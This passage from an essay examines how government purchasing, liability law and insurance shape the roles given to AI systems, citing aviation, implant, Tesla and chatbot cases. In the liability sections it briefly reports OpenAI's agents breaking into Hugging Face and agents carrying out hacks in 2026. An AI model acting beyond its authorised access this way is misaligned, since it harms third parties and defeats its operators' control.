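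### Where purchasing power runs out

Governments buy a much smaller share of AI than of buildings. Even Anthropic's Pentagon contract was small compared with the other business the company feared losing. A supplier that sells mostly to other customers may decline a government order that is inconvenient to fill, as most carmakers did in 1968, or build a special version for the government without changing what it sells to everyone else.

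Cheap introductory offers weaken an agency's ability to enforce its terms by withholding payment. Withholding 20% of the fee matters to a contractor that earns $5 million a year from the contract, but an agency that pays $1 for a year's use of a model, as some American agencies have, can withhold only 20 cents. The agency can still threaten to leave, which gives a vendor that hopes to charge full price later some reason to comply.

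A small buyer can still pay for something useful that nobody sells yet, as the GSA did with airbags. It might order a tamper-proof record of whether a person opened a file before approving a decision. A vendor that has built this for one agency can offer it to banks and insurers at little extra cost. Governments could also create steady work for people who test AI agents independently, as the Californian cities did for architects. I don't expect either to spread widely without a further push, such as a regulator or an insurer asking for the record.

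The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) examined AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of their provisions were boilerplate, while 2.4% dealt with fairness or accountability. The low second figure doesn't necessarily mean the contracts were weak on accountability, since one excellent clause in a contract with 40 provisions would make up only 2.5% of the total. The more worrying finding is that many agencies lack the staff to judge how well a system performs or to negotiate over what it may do. States also share contracts to save effort, so one state's weak terms can apply to agencies in many others.

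The problem extends beyond American states. In *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), officials from several countries, working through the OECD, agreed that agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

Governments also acquire much of their AI without making an obvious purchase. Case-management software that an agency has used for eight years may start summarising files and suggesting decisions after an update. The Federation of American Scientists notes that AI often arrives through renewals of broader technology contracts, some of which last a decade or more. M-25-22 covers renewals as well as new contracts, but leaves out common commercial products with some AI inside, such as word processors. That exception saves a great deal of paperwork, but it also means the memo doesn't cover a word processor's AI when an agency uses it to draft refusal letters.

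Canada handles this better, at least in its written rules. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new assessment when an existing system changes significantly, but not for a security patch. Someone still has to notice the change. A term like the one in the benefits contract, which keeps new functions off until the agency approves them, makes this the responsibility of the vendor, who knows what is in the update.

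Purchasing rules can also change quickly. The two OMB memoranda replaced a pair from the Biden administration, whose memorandum on buying AI had lasted only about six months. The GSA's AI clause went through three versions in 2026. Vendors will hesitate to spend a year building a feature for a rule that may not last that long. Canada's directive has been in force since 2019, with periodic revisions, which gives vendors more reason to build for it.

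Putting the rules into a statute would make them harder to withdraw, but it would not guarantee compliance. Most of the government's busiest web pages still fall short of Section 508, which is a statute. An agency that can afford only one improvement would probably do better to hire someone to test what its vendors deliver than to have its lawyers write a longer contract clause.

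## What liability and insurance have achieved

Benefit claimants usually can't enforce the contract under which an agency bought its AI, but they may be able to sue if the AI harms them. Liability law determines who pays for such harm, so it affects how much a deployer expects to lose by widening a system's role. The advantage is that a deployer that expects to pay has reason to work out which roles are safe, so no official has to do so in advance.

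### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Under negligence, an injured person must show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. In the simplest version of the refund model, clerks cost $200,000 a year and prevent $250,000 of loss, so a court could find the company negligent for dropping them. The company would then owe the whole loss instead of 40% of it, so it would do better to keep the clerks.

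Strict liability makes defendants pay for harm they cause, however careful they were. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay if the animal hurts someone.

Product liability falls on the maker or seller of a defective product. It can be strict, but American courts often judge a product's design by asking whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one, a test close to negligence. If a model's developer has to pay for bad refunds, the company using the model may bear a smaller share of the cost and have even less reason to employ clerks. The developer would then have reason to improve the model or to require human review in its terms of use.

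| Rule | Who pays for an error | Without review, 50 extra errors a year | With a better model, 39 extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company, if it was careless | Company keeps review | Company drops review, and others bear $117,000 of the loss |
| Strict liability | The company | Company keeps review | Company drops review and pays the full $195,000 |
| Product liability | The developer, if the model was defective | Company drops review unless the developer's terms require it | Same |

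Negligence and strict liability lead to the same decisions about review here, but they can lead to different decisions about whether to use the agent at all. Suppose the agent saves $10,000 a year in wages on refunds for overseas orders but makes errors that cost $15,000. A court hearing a negligence claim would probably ask how carefully the company ran the agent, not whether the agent should have handled overseas orders. If the company bears 40% of the loss under negligence, it still gains $4,000 a year and would keep using the agent. Under strict liability it would bear the whole loss and be $5,000 a year worse off, so it would give those orders back to the clerks.

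### Why deployers seldom bear the whole loss

Even under strict liability, a company pays nothing if nobody makes a claim. If half of the customers who lose money notice and complain, and 70% of those who complain can prove that the agent caused the loss, the company pays for 35% of the harm. With the original figures, that is $87,500, well below the cost of review.

It can be very hard to prove what caused a harm when AI agents are involved. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI did not realise it was responsible until nearly a week later, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to a Reuters report cited in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026). A smaller victim might never have learned whose agents they were. In lending or hiring, a rejected applicant may not even know that software made the decision.

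A company also can't lose more than it owns. If a start-up has $2 million in assets and its agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of damage, the expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the start-up expects to lose at most $20,000. It would refuse to pay $100,000 for a safeguard that removed the danger, although the safeguard is worth five times that. Kahn's newsletter also reports that Character.ai, a chatbot company that families had sued over harm to teenagers, has filed for bankruptcy. Whatever the reason, people with claims against a bankrupt company often recover only part of what it owes them.

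For the largest harms, such as an attack that shuts down a power grid, even a very rich developer could not pay everyone harmed. Courts can award more than the harm done to make up for cases that never reach court, but this doesn't help when the defendant has run out of money. Compulsory insurance can still pay victims then, up to the policy's limit.

### Workplace deaths

Workers' compensation gives some of the best evidence that making organisations pay for harm can prevent it. American employers pay for injuries at work whether or not they were at fault, and in return their workers generally can't sue them. Most employers buy insurance to cover this, and a large firm's premium depends heavily on its own injury record, so a fatal accident can raise its premium for years.

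*Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1989) combined a 1982 household survey with new official data on workplace deaths to examine how death rates varied with the benefits that injured workers could get. Its estimates imply that workplace death rates would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation. Premiums overstated what the system cost employers, mainly because wages were lower where benefits were better.

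Every state already had workers' compensation by 1982, so Viscusi and Moore could compare generous systems with less generous ones but had to extrapolate to a country with none. The economist Price Fishback found that fatal accidents in coal mines rose as states introduced workers' compensation. Miners worked far apart underground, where supervision was expensive, so mine owners may have found it cheaper to pay for accidents than to prevent them, while miners had less to lose by taking risks.

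Together, the studies suggest that liability makes work safer when the party that pays can control the danger at reasonable cost. A company running a refund agent is well placed to do this, since it can cap payments and choose which refunds its clerks review.

### Small aircraft

In 1994 the General Aviation Revitalization Act barred people injured in small aircraft in the United States from suing the manufacturer once the aircraft was 18 years old. Manufacturers could do little to change the design of planes they had sold long before, so any change in accidents after a plane turned 18 probably came from what its owner and pilot did.

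Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this cut-off to study a sample of 20,000 aircraft between 1982 and 2003. They compared how accident rates changed after the Act for older and younger planes, allowing for age, model and year. Losing the right to sue was associated with an 11% fall in the chance of an accident, from about 7.4 to 6.6 per 1,000 aircraft a year. The fall was almost the same for planes that turned 18 after the Act. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the law had changed in 1987 and found no such fall.

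Pilots and owners seem to have become more careful. Night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by an estimated 67%, although from a low level. Owners retired more of their old planes, and more pilots wore seat belts and filed flight plans. In Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok cites the published version's estimate of a 13.6% fall in accidents and attributes the fall largely to modest changes in how much people flew and in what conditions.

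The limit on liability shifted the burden of taking care from manufacturers to pilots and made flying old planes safer. The study can't show whether weaker liability made new planes less safe, because it was designed to hold manufacturers' choices fixed.

Heavy liability had already helped drive new planes off the market. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that manufacturers' liability costs rose 775% between 1976 and 1986, and blames these costs for a 90% drop in sales of new aircraft. People kept flying old planes or built their own. Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Recession and expensive fuel also hurt sales in those years, so liability may not be the only cause of the drop. But after the Act, Cessna resumed production of small planes and Piper came back from bankruptcy.

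The comparison with AI depends on who has control similar to the pilot's. Someone who connects a personal agent to a bank account and tells it to trade shares has considerable control, and might be more careful if nobody would cover the losses. A person whose benefit claim is rejected by an agent has no control over the agent, so making that person bear the loss would not prevent any harm.

### Medical implants

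Liability can also make a supplier abandon a use. Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed. Patients could get little from Vitek, so many sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied the plastic. DuPont had not designed the implants, and suppliers like it usually warned device makers that they took no responsibility for testing. Suppliers nevertheless began refusing to provide materials for all kinds of implants, including ones with no record of trouble.

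In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, which were involved in the lawsuits. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. It also fell relative to patenting by foreign firms, which could buy materials elsewhere. This difference makes the supply problem a more likely cause than a general loss of faith in implants.

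Congress exempted material suppliers from most of this liability in 1998, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, though that figure doesn't subtract any injuries the devices would have caused. Liability had slowed the development of useful products for patients who needed a heart valve or an artificial joint, without making a dangerous product safer.

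The result doesn't show that liability usually stifles invention. Two earlier studies, which Galasso and Luo discuss, found that higher liability went with more research and patenting on average, probably because firms tried to invent safer products. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo's separate study of medical device lawsuits, found that firms introduced fewer new products in the categories involved but not in others, and that they didn't patent less.

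AI models resemble the plastic more than the implant, because a developer sells one product to thousands of businesses it knows little about. Galasso and Luo warn that a large supplier may leave markets where harm is hard to predict and its customers are small enough to go bankrupt, and they name AI as an example. If a developer were sued over medical agents, it might ban all medical use. That would narrow AI's role, but it would remove safe agents that book appointments along with dangerous ones that prescribe drugs.

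Kahn warns that strict liability could also have the opposite result by pushing AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for what a hospital does with its model might prefer to run the diagnostic service itself, so that it can control how the model is used. It would then have more control over the model's role and more to gain from widening it.

### A chatbot's promise and a hiring tool's rejections

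Courts have begun to decide who is liable for AI in ordinary business. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly replied that Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had said.

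In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Shortly afterwards, reporters could not find the chatbot on the airline's site, and the airline did not explain why. The ruling makes it hard for a deployer to blame its software. But few people will go to a tribunal for C$812, so the airline may have paid little of the total cost of such errors.

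*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the liability of a software supplier. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools, and got none of them. He alleged that the tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Lin let him sue Workday as an agent of the employers. She reasoned that if Workday's tools recommended some applicants and rejected others, as Mobley alleged, the employers had delegated part of the hiring decision to Workday. A company that supplied only email or a spreadsheet would have had no part in that decision.

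In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that employers using its software had turned down 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, so the case could become very large. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate.

Under this reasoning, a supplier that gives its software a narrower role is less likely to be sued. But suppliers may change only how they describe the software. A tool that "ranks" applicants has much the same effect as one that rejects them if employers never look past the first page, so a court would have to examine how employers use it.

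### The verdict against Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance software on. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury held Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash that the company had blamed on the driver. The jury found that the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped drivers become inattentive, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement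 offer before the trial, Electrek (2026) reports.

A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla's appeal was listed as pending when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups filed a brief supporting the company on 9 July. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They argue that very large awards discourage useful innovation. A Florida bill to restrict such lawsuits stalled in March.

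The punitive damages matter a great deal for deterrence. If Tesla's $43 million is 33% of the compensation, the jury valued the whole harm at about $129 million. Without punitive damages, Tesla would pay only a third of the harm even when it lost. With them it pays $243 million, nearly twice the harm, so it would bear the full cost of such crashes on average if it lost about 53% of the cases. Under the three-to-one limit, it would have to lose about 76%.

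Tesla probably won't lose that often, partly because drivers really are to blame in many crashes. Federal investigators found that the driver in a fatal Texas crash had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the software (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Tesla also settles some cases, including one over a pedestrian killed by a car using its "Full Self-Driving" software (DaSilva, 2026, *Tesla Quietly Settles Suit Over Pedestrian Killed By FSD*). A confidential settlement can compensate a family, but other manufacturers learn little from it about what they should change.

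It is too early to say whether the verdict has made Tesla's cars safer. The company stopped using the name Autopilot in its California marketing in early 2026, but the state had threatened to suspend its licence to sell cars there, so the verdict may not have caused the change.

### Manufacturers that take over the driver's responsibility

Mercedes-Benz, unlike Tesla, said in 2022 that it would accept responsibility for crashes its Drive Pilot system caused while driving the car. The driver could read or watch a film, but had to take over within about ten seconds of an alert. Mercedes did not promise to pay for crashes caused by a driver who ignored the alert.

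Drive Pilot's role was very narrow. In the United States, it worked only on approved motorways, in daylight and good weather, in traffic moving at up to 40 miles per hour. A manufacturer that expects to pay for crashes has good reason to set such limits, although regulators also influenced them. The limits also made the system less valuable to buyers. Mercedes left it out of the revised S-Class in January 2026, which news reports attributed to weak demand and high costs. The case is some evidence that accepting liability keeps a role narrow, but also that a role can be too narrow to sell well.

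Britain has written a similar division of responsibility into law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each self-driving vehicle must have an authorised company that is responsible for how it drives. The person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted for the way the vehicle drives itself but must take over when it gives proper warning, and is still responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. A 2018 law requires the vehicle's insurer to compensate victims first. The insurer can then recover the money from the manufacturer if the vehicle was at fault, so victims don't have to prove a software defect before getting paid.

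The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so it has no results yet. Its approach suits driving because the car can record exactly when the software was in control. It would be harder to apply to an agent that drafts half of a legal contract and leaves a lawyer to finish it.

### Europe's new rules for software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) updates product liability for software. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and each member country applies it through national law. Software now counts as a product, and an introductory passage lists AI developers as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes. A company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer.

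An injured person still has to prove that a product was defective, that they were harmed and that the defect caused the harm, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely, though the manufacturer may rebut this. Manufacturers can't use a contract to avoid liability to an injured person, and they are liable for faulty updates under their control.

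The directive's main gap is purely financial loss, such as that from a wrongly refused loan or a bad share trade. The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the customer, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), and the directive would not change that. Most of what office agents do could cost people money without injuring anyone, so their victims will have to rely on contracts, negligence or other national laws. Free open-source software developed outside commercial activity is also exempt. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers may be tempted to use this defence for models they don't fully understand.

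One provision could make deployers more cautious about widening a role. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, becomes liable as its manufacturer. A modification can be substantial if it changes the product's purpose in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee and makes it more dangerous. Suppose a private clinic buys an agent to book appointments and connects it to the prescription system so that it can renew medicines. If a defect in the altered agent led it to renew the wrong drug, the clinic might have to compensate an injured patient even if the clinic had not been careless. Courts have yet to decide whether adding a tool counts as a modification.

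The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm from careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, and a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. But the AI Act mainly sets rules for companies rather than compensating people they have harmed.

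### Proposals in the United States

Two US Senate bills from 2025 would assign liability differently. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June, would protect developers from lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models, if the developers publish certain information about how the models work. The professionals would then be responsible for errors.

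After the hacking incidents of summer 2026, senators from both parties pressed for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI (Law360, 30 September 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Any such bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its new term begins in January 2027. OpenAI faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

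Porcaro wants courts to impose strict liability for advanced AI by treating it as "ultrahazardous", like blasting with explosives, because some risk remains however careful the developer is. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Both proposals base liability on what a model is or can do. A rule based on roles might instead apply strict liability only when a company lets such a model act on the open internet, so the company could easily avoid it by not giving the model that role.

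### What insurers exclude and require

Insurance weakens all of these incentives if the premium is flat, as in the refund model, but can preserve them if the premium depends on the company's own record. Workers' compensation probably saved lives partly because its premiums were set this way.

So far, many insurers have preferred to avoid AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted broader wording for some other policies that excludes claims connected with almost any use of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked regulators to allow such exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them. Insurers particularly fear that one faulty model could cause losses for thousands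 of customers at once.

A blanket exclusion applies equally to a tool that drafts letters and an agent that pays bills, so a company can't get better cover by choosing the safer one. The company still bears its own losses, which should make a large company more careful. But if a small company can't pay, its victims bear the loss.

Some newer insurance policies cover AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering one, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. If a chatbot gave correct answers 95% of the time when Armilla tested it and its accuracy later fell to 85%, the policy could pay for the resulting losses. This rewards a company for keeping a model accurate, but a chatbot whose error rate stayed at 5% might do great harm without triggering the policy.

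The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up launched the same year, comes closer to insuring a role because it attaches conditions that depend on what the system may do. It links insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1, whose requirements include limits on the tools an agent may use and safeguards against unauthorised actions.

It is much harder to tell whether the price also depends on human review, because insurers seldom publish their premiums for AI. A simple test would be to ask for two quotes for the same AI model, one with a person approving each payment and one without. In the simplest refund model, the company would keep its clerks only if cover without review cost at least $200,000 a year more than cover with it. An insurer that paid for every error would expect to pay out $250,000 more without review, so a premium that reflected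 the risk would be enough to make the company keep them.

Insurers have done something similar with computer security. After ransomware attacks became expensive around 2020, many refused to insure companies that did not require a second proof of identity at login. Insurers could easily check for this and had thousands of claims to learn from. They have far fewer claims involving AI agents, and their customers can change an agent's permissions the day after an audit.

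### Blaming the human reviewer

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. A company might keep an AI agent in a wide role and put a clerk's name on every decision, which would shift the blame for errors to the clerk without reducing the harm they cause.

Courts have blamed the reviewer most clearly in cases about lawyers. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. The researcher Damien Charlotin has since collected more than a thousand decisions from around the world about AI-generated errors in court filings. The penalties have not ended the problem, though nobody knows how many more false citations lawyers would have filed without them. Blaming the lawyer is reasonable here, since looking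 up a case takes a few minutes and the lawyer chose to use the tool.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she was crossing a road, while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone. Federal investigators criticised both Vasquez and Uber, which had cut the number of people in each car from two to one and had done little to check that drivers were paying attention. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

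The car's role changed even though Vasquez was blamed. Uber stopped testing at once, and Arizona suspended its permission to test. Nine months later, Uber resumed testing on public roads at lower speeds with two people in each car, and in 2020 it sold the business. These changes came years before the conviction, because a death on a public road had brought publicity and attention from regulators, which a wrongly refused refund would not.

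In civil cases, employers generally have to pay for harm that their staff carelessly cause at work, so a company can't easily pass a customer's loss on to its own clerk. The worry that losses will fall on the reviewer is more serious when the reviewer isn't an employee, but is instead a car's driver, a self-employed doctor or the user of a personal agent, for example. The RISE Act would make this worry more serious still. Europe's directive protects victims better, because a manufacturer's liability to an injured person isn't reduced when a third party, such as a reviewer at another company, also failed to prevent the harm.

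A company can also cite a clerk's signature as evidence that it took reasonable care. If the refund company reviews only its 10,000 largest refunds, a four-minute check of each costs $20,000 a year and catches half of the 50 errors, while a 30-second check costs $2,500 and catches 5% of them. The longer check leaves the company $95,000 better off if it must pay for every error that gets through, but $17,500 worse off if a signature is enough to excuse it. A court can avoid rewarding the shorter check by asking how long the clerks had, what they could see and how many planted errors they caught.
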